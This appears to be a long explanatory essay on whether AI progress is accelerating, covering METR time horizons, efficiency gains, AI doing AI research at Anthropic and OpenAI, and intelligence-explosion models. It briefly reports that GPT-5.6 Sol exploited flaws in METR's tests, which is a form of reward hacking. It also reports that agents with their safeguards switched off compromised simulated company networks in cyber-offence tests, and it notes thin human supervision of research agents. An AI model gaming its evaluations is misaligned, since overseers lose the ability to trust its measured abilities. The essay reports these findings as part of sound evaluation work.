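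Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. If a model gets all but one digit of a sum right, an exact-match test gives it zero. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models' scores improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility for long answers.

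Partial credit helps researchers anticipate improvement, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. This problem is much larger in long tasks, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If an agent completes each step of a 50-step task with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length completed half the time |
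|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Raising reliability from 90 to 95 percent barely changes the success rate, but raising it from 95 to 99 percent makes an agent that usually failed succeed most of the time. In the last column, the same improvement is gradual, with the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time roughly doubling whenever the error rate halves.

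A recent security test showed a much sharper change. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI agents can break into simulated company networks. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the hardest of these networks, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed.

The two models score similarly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra has 166 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A small general improvement may therefore have made a large difference to performance on this task.

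The 50-step model explains only part of the change. Suppose the institute had run each agent ten times. At 95 percent reliability per step, an agent would have a 45 percent chance of failing all ten runs. To have a better-than-even chance of succeeding in all ten, it would need about 99.9 percent reliability per step, or a fiftieth as many errors. That is a lot of improvement to expect between two AI models released within six months of each other.

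Real agents can also notice a mistake and try again. With one independent retry at each step, an agent that is 95 percent reliable would complete 88 percent of 50-step tasks instead of 8 percent, so better error correction could explain much of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have lacked one ability the task required, as Yudkowsky's threshold argument would suggest. Comparing how far the failed runs got would help separate these explanations, because a single missing ability should stop them all at about the same point.

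The test shows that a practical ability can go from absent to dependable between one model and the next, but not that the agents could beat a well-guarded company's network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents extra access at the start. There had also been an intermediate step in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network.

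### The length of tasks that agents can complete

Time horizons are less prone to this illusion because they measure how long a task can get before an agent starts to fail. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. It usually quotes the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

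METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run, but the doubling time has since shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time separately for 2024 and for 2025 up to August, and found faster progress but no very large jumps. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

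| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 6 months | 4 times |
| 2025, up to August | 4.4 months | 6.5 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In late 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The best models went from 5 hours to 40, which is three doublings, in at most a year.

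It is less clear whether the pace is still increasing. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, already estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from models released in 2025. On that estimate, progress was very fast throughout 2026 but did not speed up further.

The measurements are now too imprecise to show whether progress has been steady. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before the November update. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to over a year of progress at the current rate. An interval that wide could easily hide a moderate jump.

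Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

Unlike most jobs, METR's older tasks also had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

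Others have found a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google find in their own work with those extrapolated from METR's data. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

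Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. His comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 40-hour time horizon can replace an employee for a week. It is a weaker objection to METR's trend on the tasks METR tested, because much of the gap comes from applying that trend to different work.

### Doing more with the same computing power

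Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance. If it triples in a year, matching the result of a $90 million training run would cost $30 million a year later, even if chips did not improve.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that efficiency in image recognition has improved about threefold a year since 2012. Language models have improved at a similar or perhaps higher rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold a year for modern models. Some of the difference may be because the second estimate uses a different method and covers a shorter period, so these two figures alone don't prove that progress has accelerated.

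Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. This fits Christiano's view of how technology improves and helps explain how progress can stay smooth when most individual ideas fail.

Developers have also increased the computing power used in the largest training runs about fourfold each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this means effective computing power grows about 12-fold a year, or 24-fold if the efficiency gain is sixfold. But effective computing power is an input, and the same increase can have very different effects on what a model can do.

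Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders typically overestimated the figure.

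A shortage of chips may therefore slow AI less than those outside estimates suggested. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. But people who watch only the size of training runs could miss much of the progress, and faster research could speed it up without the runs getting larger.

### Anthropic's faster progress

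The best evidence of such a bend is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

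Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The time-horizon data fit the lower figure somewhat better. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 1.7 times as fast as the 2024 rate and 1.2 times as fast as the rate in 2025 up to August.

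An index can also make progress look faster or slower than it is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a thermometer, no scale of AI capability has units of constant size. A model that scores higher is probably better, but a rise from 160 to 165 points may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 155. If points have become easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration.

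METR does not think faster growth in computing power explains the current acceleration in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year.

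Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models. This independence makes the finding more credible, but METR says much of the redacted evidence is open to more than one interpretation.

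The finding is directly relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

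On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The published data allow for this distinction, since the estimate of 1.9 is just below two and its confidence interval extends to both sides of two. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

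### A jump, a bend or a continuation

These measurements suggest that progress has sped up. After a year at 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its old trend. Growth in time horizons from 5 to 40 hours would have taken 21 months at the long-run rate, so the best models are at least 9 months ahead of that trend. Both changes are large for a field in which products become outdated within months, but neither is a discontinuity, because progress came through a series of intermediate models.

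An industry's total can grow faster even when no company's growth speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd notes that the total revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, so the total would accelerate just because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it. Progress in benchmark records could accelerate for the same reason if a company that improves faster takes the lead. METR's estimate for Anthropic alone avoids this problem, so the evidence of acceleration is stronger for Anthropic than for the whole industry.

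This record supports Christiano's expectation of intermediate steps better than Yudkowsky's expectation of a jump, but it cannot rule out a threshold that no system has reached or guarantee that progress will stay smooth. Fifteen of the trends in AI Impacts' study had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sharp change like the present one is a reason to watch more closely for a jump.

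## How much AI research AI already does

METR attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. AI companies have begun to publish figures on that help, but "AI does the research" can mean anything from typing code to choosing what to study.

Epoch AI divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. It lists more than sixty tasks across these categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt, but OpenAI and Anthropic have built on it in their own reports.

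### From writing code to choosing a direction

AI agents have progressed furthest in writing code. The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agreed.

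Some of this code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would not have had an engineer work on them for that long, so counting the four years as time saved would exaggerate the benefit.

Agents are also good at running experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean that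 real training runs could be 52 times as fast.

Agents' ability to come up with ideas is harder to judge. Anthropic had a team of agents study whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. A clear score lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works, but most research questions don't have one.

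To test AI models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the AI's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But on another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, AI would have the better suggestion about 42 percent of the time, which would make it useful for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher.

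Agents still get stuck on problems that people can solve. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's research, that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

People still choose the direction of research. Anthropic sees large gaps in Claude's ability to decide which goals are worth pursuing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff set research priorities, judge which results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

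### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to cover all of this work with one index. According to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each task an automation level.

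The levels come from Epoch AI and resemble those for self-driving cars. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, the top of the scale, AI works with no human involvement at all. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|
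| People, with little or no help from AI | Less than 10% |
| People and AI together | More than 64% |
| AI, with a person supervising (level 4) | About 26% |
| AI alone (level 5) | 0% |

KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, citing Reuters, reports that AI led only 1 percent of the work in March. The underlying change may have been less abrupt than the jump from 1 to 26 percent suggests, because a task counts towards the total only when AI moves from sharing the work to leading it. If people and AI were already sharing most tasks in March, a modest improvement could have let AI start leading many of those tasks at about the same time.

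Claude also supplied both the evidence and the grades. A separate grading model helps only if it doesn't share the first model's blind spots. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

The zero at level 5 means that Anthropic had found no part of its research without human involvement. Supervision may be thin, however, since about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. In a sample week in July, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research computing power, and about 12 percent of the portion used for research that AI carried out. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it classified work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally.

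### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published a call for AI companies to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

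By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort rather than results, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

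In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code. By August they also gave researchers a lot of technical help and monitored training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text they produced. This measure understates how much planning agents do, because a decision takes fewer words than a program. Still, the small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities.

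Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required someone to step in at least once.

Some of the better evidence comes from OpenAI's help desks, because it doesn't depend on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical support. Attendance at several teams' help sessions has also fallen, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. Researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but its computing power has grown too, so agents may not explain the whole increase.

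### What experts think of the results

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues examined the quality of AI-produced research in what they call shadow evaluations. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two papers, and the researchers who had done the original work rejected both.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. A model whose papers deserved acceptance half the time would have a 25% chance of failing twice in a row. The original authors were also unusually demanding judges, because they knew the problem well and had their own solution in mind. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, which is a lower standard. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.8, and they might do better.

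In Hong's November 2026 study for Epoch AI, the organisation graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. None met its staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the models' age is a weaker explanation for the poor results here.

The models in Hong's study tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is another reason to be cautious about Anthropic's index, in which Claude grades Claude's contribution. However, Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not train frontier models, so its tasks are better evidence about analysis and writing than about engineering, which agents do best.

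AI companies' own staff are more enthusiastic. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

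### Narayanan's chain

Narayanan thinks people read too much into figures like these because they conflate several claims that each need their own evidence. Researchers can delegate tasks to AI without automating them, and can automate tasks without automating the whole research process. Even an automated process need not produce faster progress, and faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

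He cites software engineering as a precedent, estimating that coding is only about a third of the job. If AI cut coding time to zero, the rest would take as long as before, so the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

OpenAI's researchers delegate long tasks to AI but often have to intervene when those tasks go wrong. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's employees reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of it. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it. It now has an automated reviewer, which Anthropic's own analysis found would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

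Narayanan and Kapoor question whether automating research would speed up progress, pointing to what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but by many measures science is not advancing any faster. If progress is limited by a shortage of something else, such as the time experts have to absorb new results, more papers won't help and may make the shortage worse. Anthropic already has a version of this problem, because its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

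Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a fortyfold speedup, which it considers far too high. It guesses that fivefold would be enough and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. All three figures allow for faster staff still having to wait for experiments, but they give this constraint very different weight.

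METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That result fits the lower figures better, unless staff became vastly more productive between March and October. It also supports Narayanan's point that gains shrink between writing code and improving models. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, its researchers guessed that AI had multiplied their output by four, and its models improved at about double the earlier rate.

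### Clark's reading

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025. The center's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts there saw AI research by AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others thought it could accelerate progress dramatically.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, made the case for acceleration in *Import AI 455* in May 2026. He thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity, because big ideas such as the transformer are rare. Most of the time, researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. They also run many variations of existing experiments. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that it can still advance the field without them,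 more slowly.

Clark supports this with a series of benchmarks, each of which he admits has flaws:

| Task | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the results of a published paper from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Compete in past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Fix real faults in software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

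In a fourth test, which is closer to what AI companies do, agents try to improve a small language model with further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, while the versions that human experts trained scored 51 percent. Clark finds the agents' scores impressive because those experts work at leading companies. He concluded that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, and estimated at least a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

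Anthropic also gives two reasons to doubt that the need for human judgement will hold AI back. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. And judgement may be an ordinary skill that AI is bad at for a while and then learns, as it did with explaining jokes.

Clark and Narayanan mostly agree about what agents can do today but disagree about how much progress depends on the work that people still do. Clark's description of the field has good support, since Genewein and colleagues also attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements. His caution about AI's creativity already looks outdated in mathematics. In May he cited a project in which an AI system attempted about 700 open problems and found 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians considered interesting. In November, Christiano cited hundreds of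 mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

But even Clark's routine loop requires someone to notice what broke and understand why. Hong's study found that models were weak at picking out the key findings, and Anthropic found that models' suggested next steps seldom improved on those of a researcher who was already on the right track. No tool can confirm that an experiment was worth running the way a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct. OpenAI expects that as agents take over the rest of the work, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

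## Whether automated research would feed on itself

If AI learns to do even the research tasks that are hardest to automate, it could develop its successors without people. Research would probably go faster, but progress would keep accelerating into an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one come sooner.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), broke I. J. Good's argument into three premises:

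1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, because developers can improve the method that produced the first system.
3. That AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers pictured as being as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he meant within decades, and he allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the sequence.

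The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, starting from 10 percent, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

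Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle within the process itself, but he still found the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large results. Alan Turing's work, for example, led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The argument requires only one skill that can improve itself, such as programming, and some link between that skill and others that people care about, such as science, so it doesn't depend on a single measure of intelligence. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation, since people or the AI systems themselves might choose not to build the next generation.

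In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that Chalmers expects afterwards. The Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns won't diminish over many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that intelligence and design ability are different, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

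Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process, and every process eventually meets physical limits. Finally, performance tends to grow more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvement.

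That last comparison depends on the scale. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds.

Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find is stronger, but one of his own examples shows that more research effort can offset this. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, yet chips kept improving because companies put far more labour and money into the work. Those companies had to hire their extra researchers, whereas AI that makes its own software more efficient can run more copies of itself as researchers on the same hardware. Whether this leads to an explosion depends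 on how fast that workforce grows compared with how fast the research becomes harder.

### Whether anyone must know the steps

In a video that Olle Häggström quotes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, objects that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build a machine smarter than people. She adds that people don't know how to build one either, or they would have done it already. She concludes that there is no basis for claiming that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, and that people should not be concerned.

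Häggström, who works at the same institute, replies that this argument would dismiss concern about any future technology, since nobody knows exactly how to build something that does not yet exist. It would also undermine forecasts of economic growth, which comes mainly from new technology. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939, because nobody had yet built one.

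Häggström shows that people can reasonably worry about an invention before they know its details. He does not show that AI will soon improve itself beyond human level, and Szilard had a more definite basis for worry, because he had already thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But AI developers do not usually specify how their systems operate. They choose a training method, and training produces the operations. Chalmers made a similar point about evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. An automated researcher would therefore need to find better training methods, but would not necessarily need to understand what makes the resulting systems intelligent.

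### A simple model of the feedback

The usual model comes from economics and is named after Charles Jones. It measures AI progress by software efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do on a given set of computers. Suppose a company's computers can run a million AI researchers. If the researchers double the efficiency of their software, the same computers can run two million, who do twice as much research each month. But the next doubling takes more research, because the easiest improvements have already been made.

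This balance depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If *r* is 1.5, efficiency doubles each time cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.59 times as much research as the last. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so the next one takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 79 percent, as long.

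The table shows the same calculation for three values of *r*. The calculation assumes that research output is proportional to labour, the number of computers stays fixed, and the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 35% longer | About 27 years |
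| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 21% shorter | About 26 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If *r* is below 1, research difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, they grow at the same rate, and efficiency grows exponentially. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and progress accelerates. Efficiency, *A*, rises at a rate proportional to *A*^(2 − 1/*r*), and progress accelerates when that exponent is greater than 1.

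In this model, an explosion is possible even with diminishing returns. At *r* = 1.5, for example, it can happen although every doubling takes more research than the one before.

Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. Suppose full automation immediately makes research ten times as fast, so that doubling efficiency takes 18 days instead of six months. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first eight still take only about 17 months in total. Efficiency grows about 250-fold in that time, compared with sevenfold at the old pace. The next doubling takes about six months, as it did before automation.

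The model accounts for the number of researchers but not how clever they are. Yet unlimited copies of an old system such as GPT-2 would achieve little, and one brilliant researcher might see what a million mediocre ones would miss. Ord therefore calls the process a labour explosion, and thinks nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion properly. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

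### Where the infinity comes from

At *r* = 1.5, all the doublings together take about 4.8 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, efficiency becomes infinite after 29 months. The first ten doublings take 26 of those months, and the infinitely many after them take about three.

This happens because the calculation keeps *r* at 1.5 forever. Real software can't improve without limit on a fixed set of computers, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. If that happened after the tenth doubling, progress would slow, but the software would already be a thousand times as efficient.

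A similar formula fitted world population well and then failed. In 1960 a model predicted that population would become infinite in 2026, because growth had been accelerating as population rose. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations' 2019 projections, which Thorstad cites, had population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow AI progress into an S-shaped curve too, but say nobody knows when. A slowdown after two doublings would leave people with a faster version of today's AI, while one after 20 would come too late to affect whether they keep control.

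### Estimates of *r*

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90 percent intervals as 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, and 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 for the other two fields. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

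For these estimates, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of research papers, a rough measure of effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that contributed much to residual connections, which language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

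Their second method used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill put efficiency growth at about threefold a year, which makes *r* slightly less than 1. But if efficiency grew sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, the same calculation gives about 1.6. Uncertainty about past efficiency growth is therefore enough by itself to put the estimate of *r* on either side of the threshold of 1.

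Chan and colleagues describe errors that could push the estimates in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years studied, so some apparent gains from better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. These estimates make an explosion plausible, but they are weak grounds for expecting one.

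### Ten times faster in a year and a half

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out what full automation might do. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

They averaged the results for the three fields and assumed that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

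This result holds only if AI does all of the research, *r* stays at its estimated level, and nothing else slows the work. It also depends on treating each gain in training efficiency as an equal gain in the number of researchers, an assumption the authors call "potentially questionable".

The averages also imply that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by about 2.6, which is generous. In Ord's account of the model, output should at most double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If output were proportional to labour and *r* stayed at about 1.4, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. That is a modest delay, so the conclusion depends much more on the other conditions.

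### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers can have ideas quickly, but they need computers to test them. If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of researchers grows a thousandfold, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power as before.

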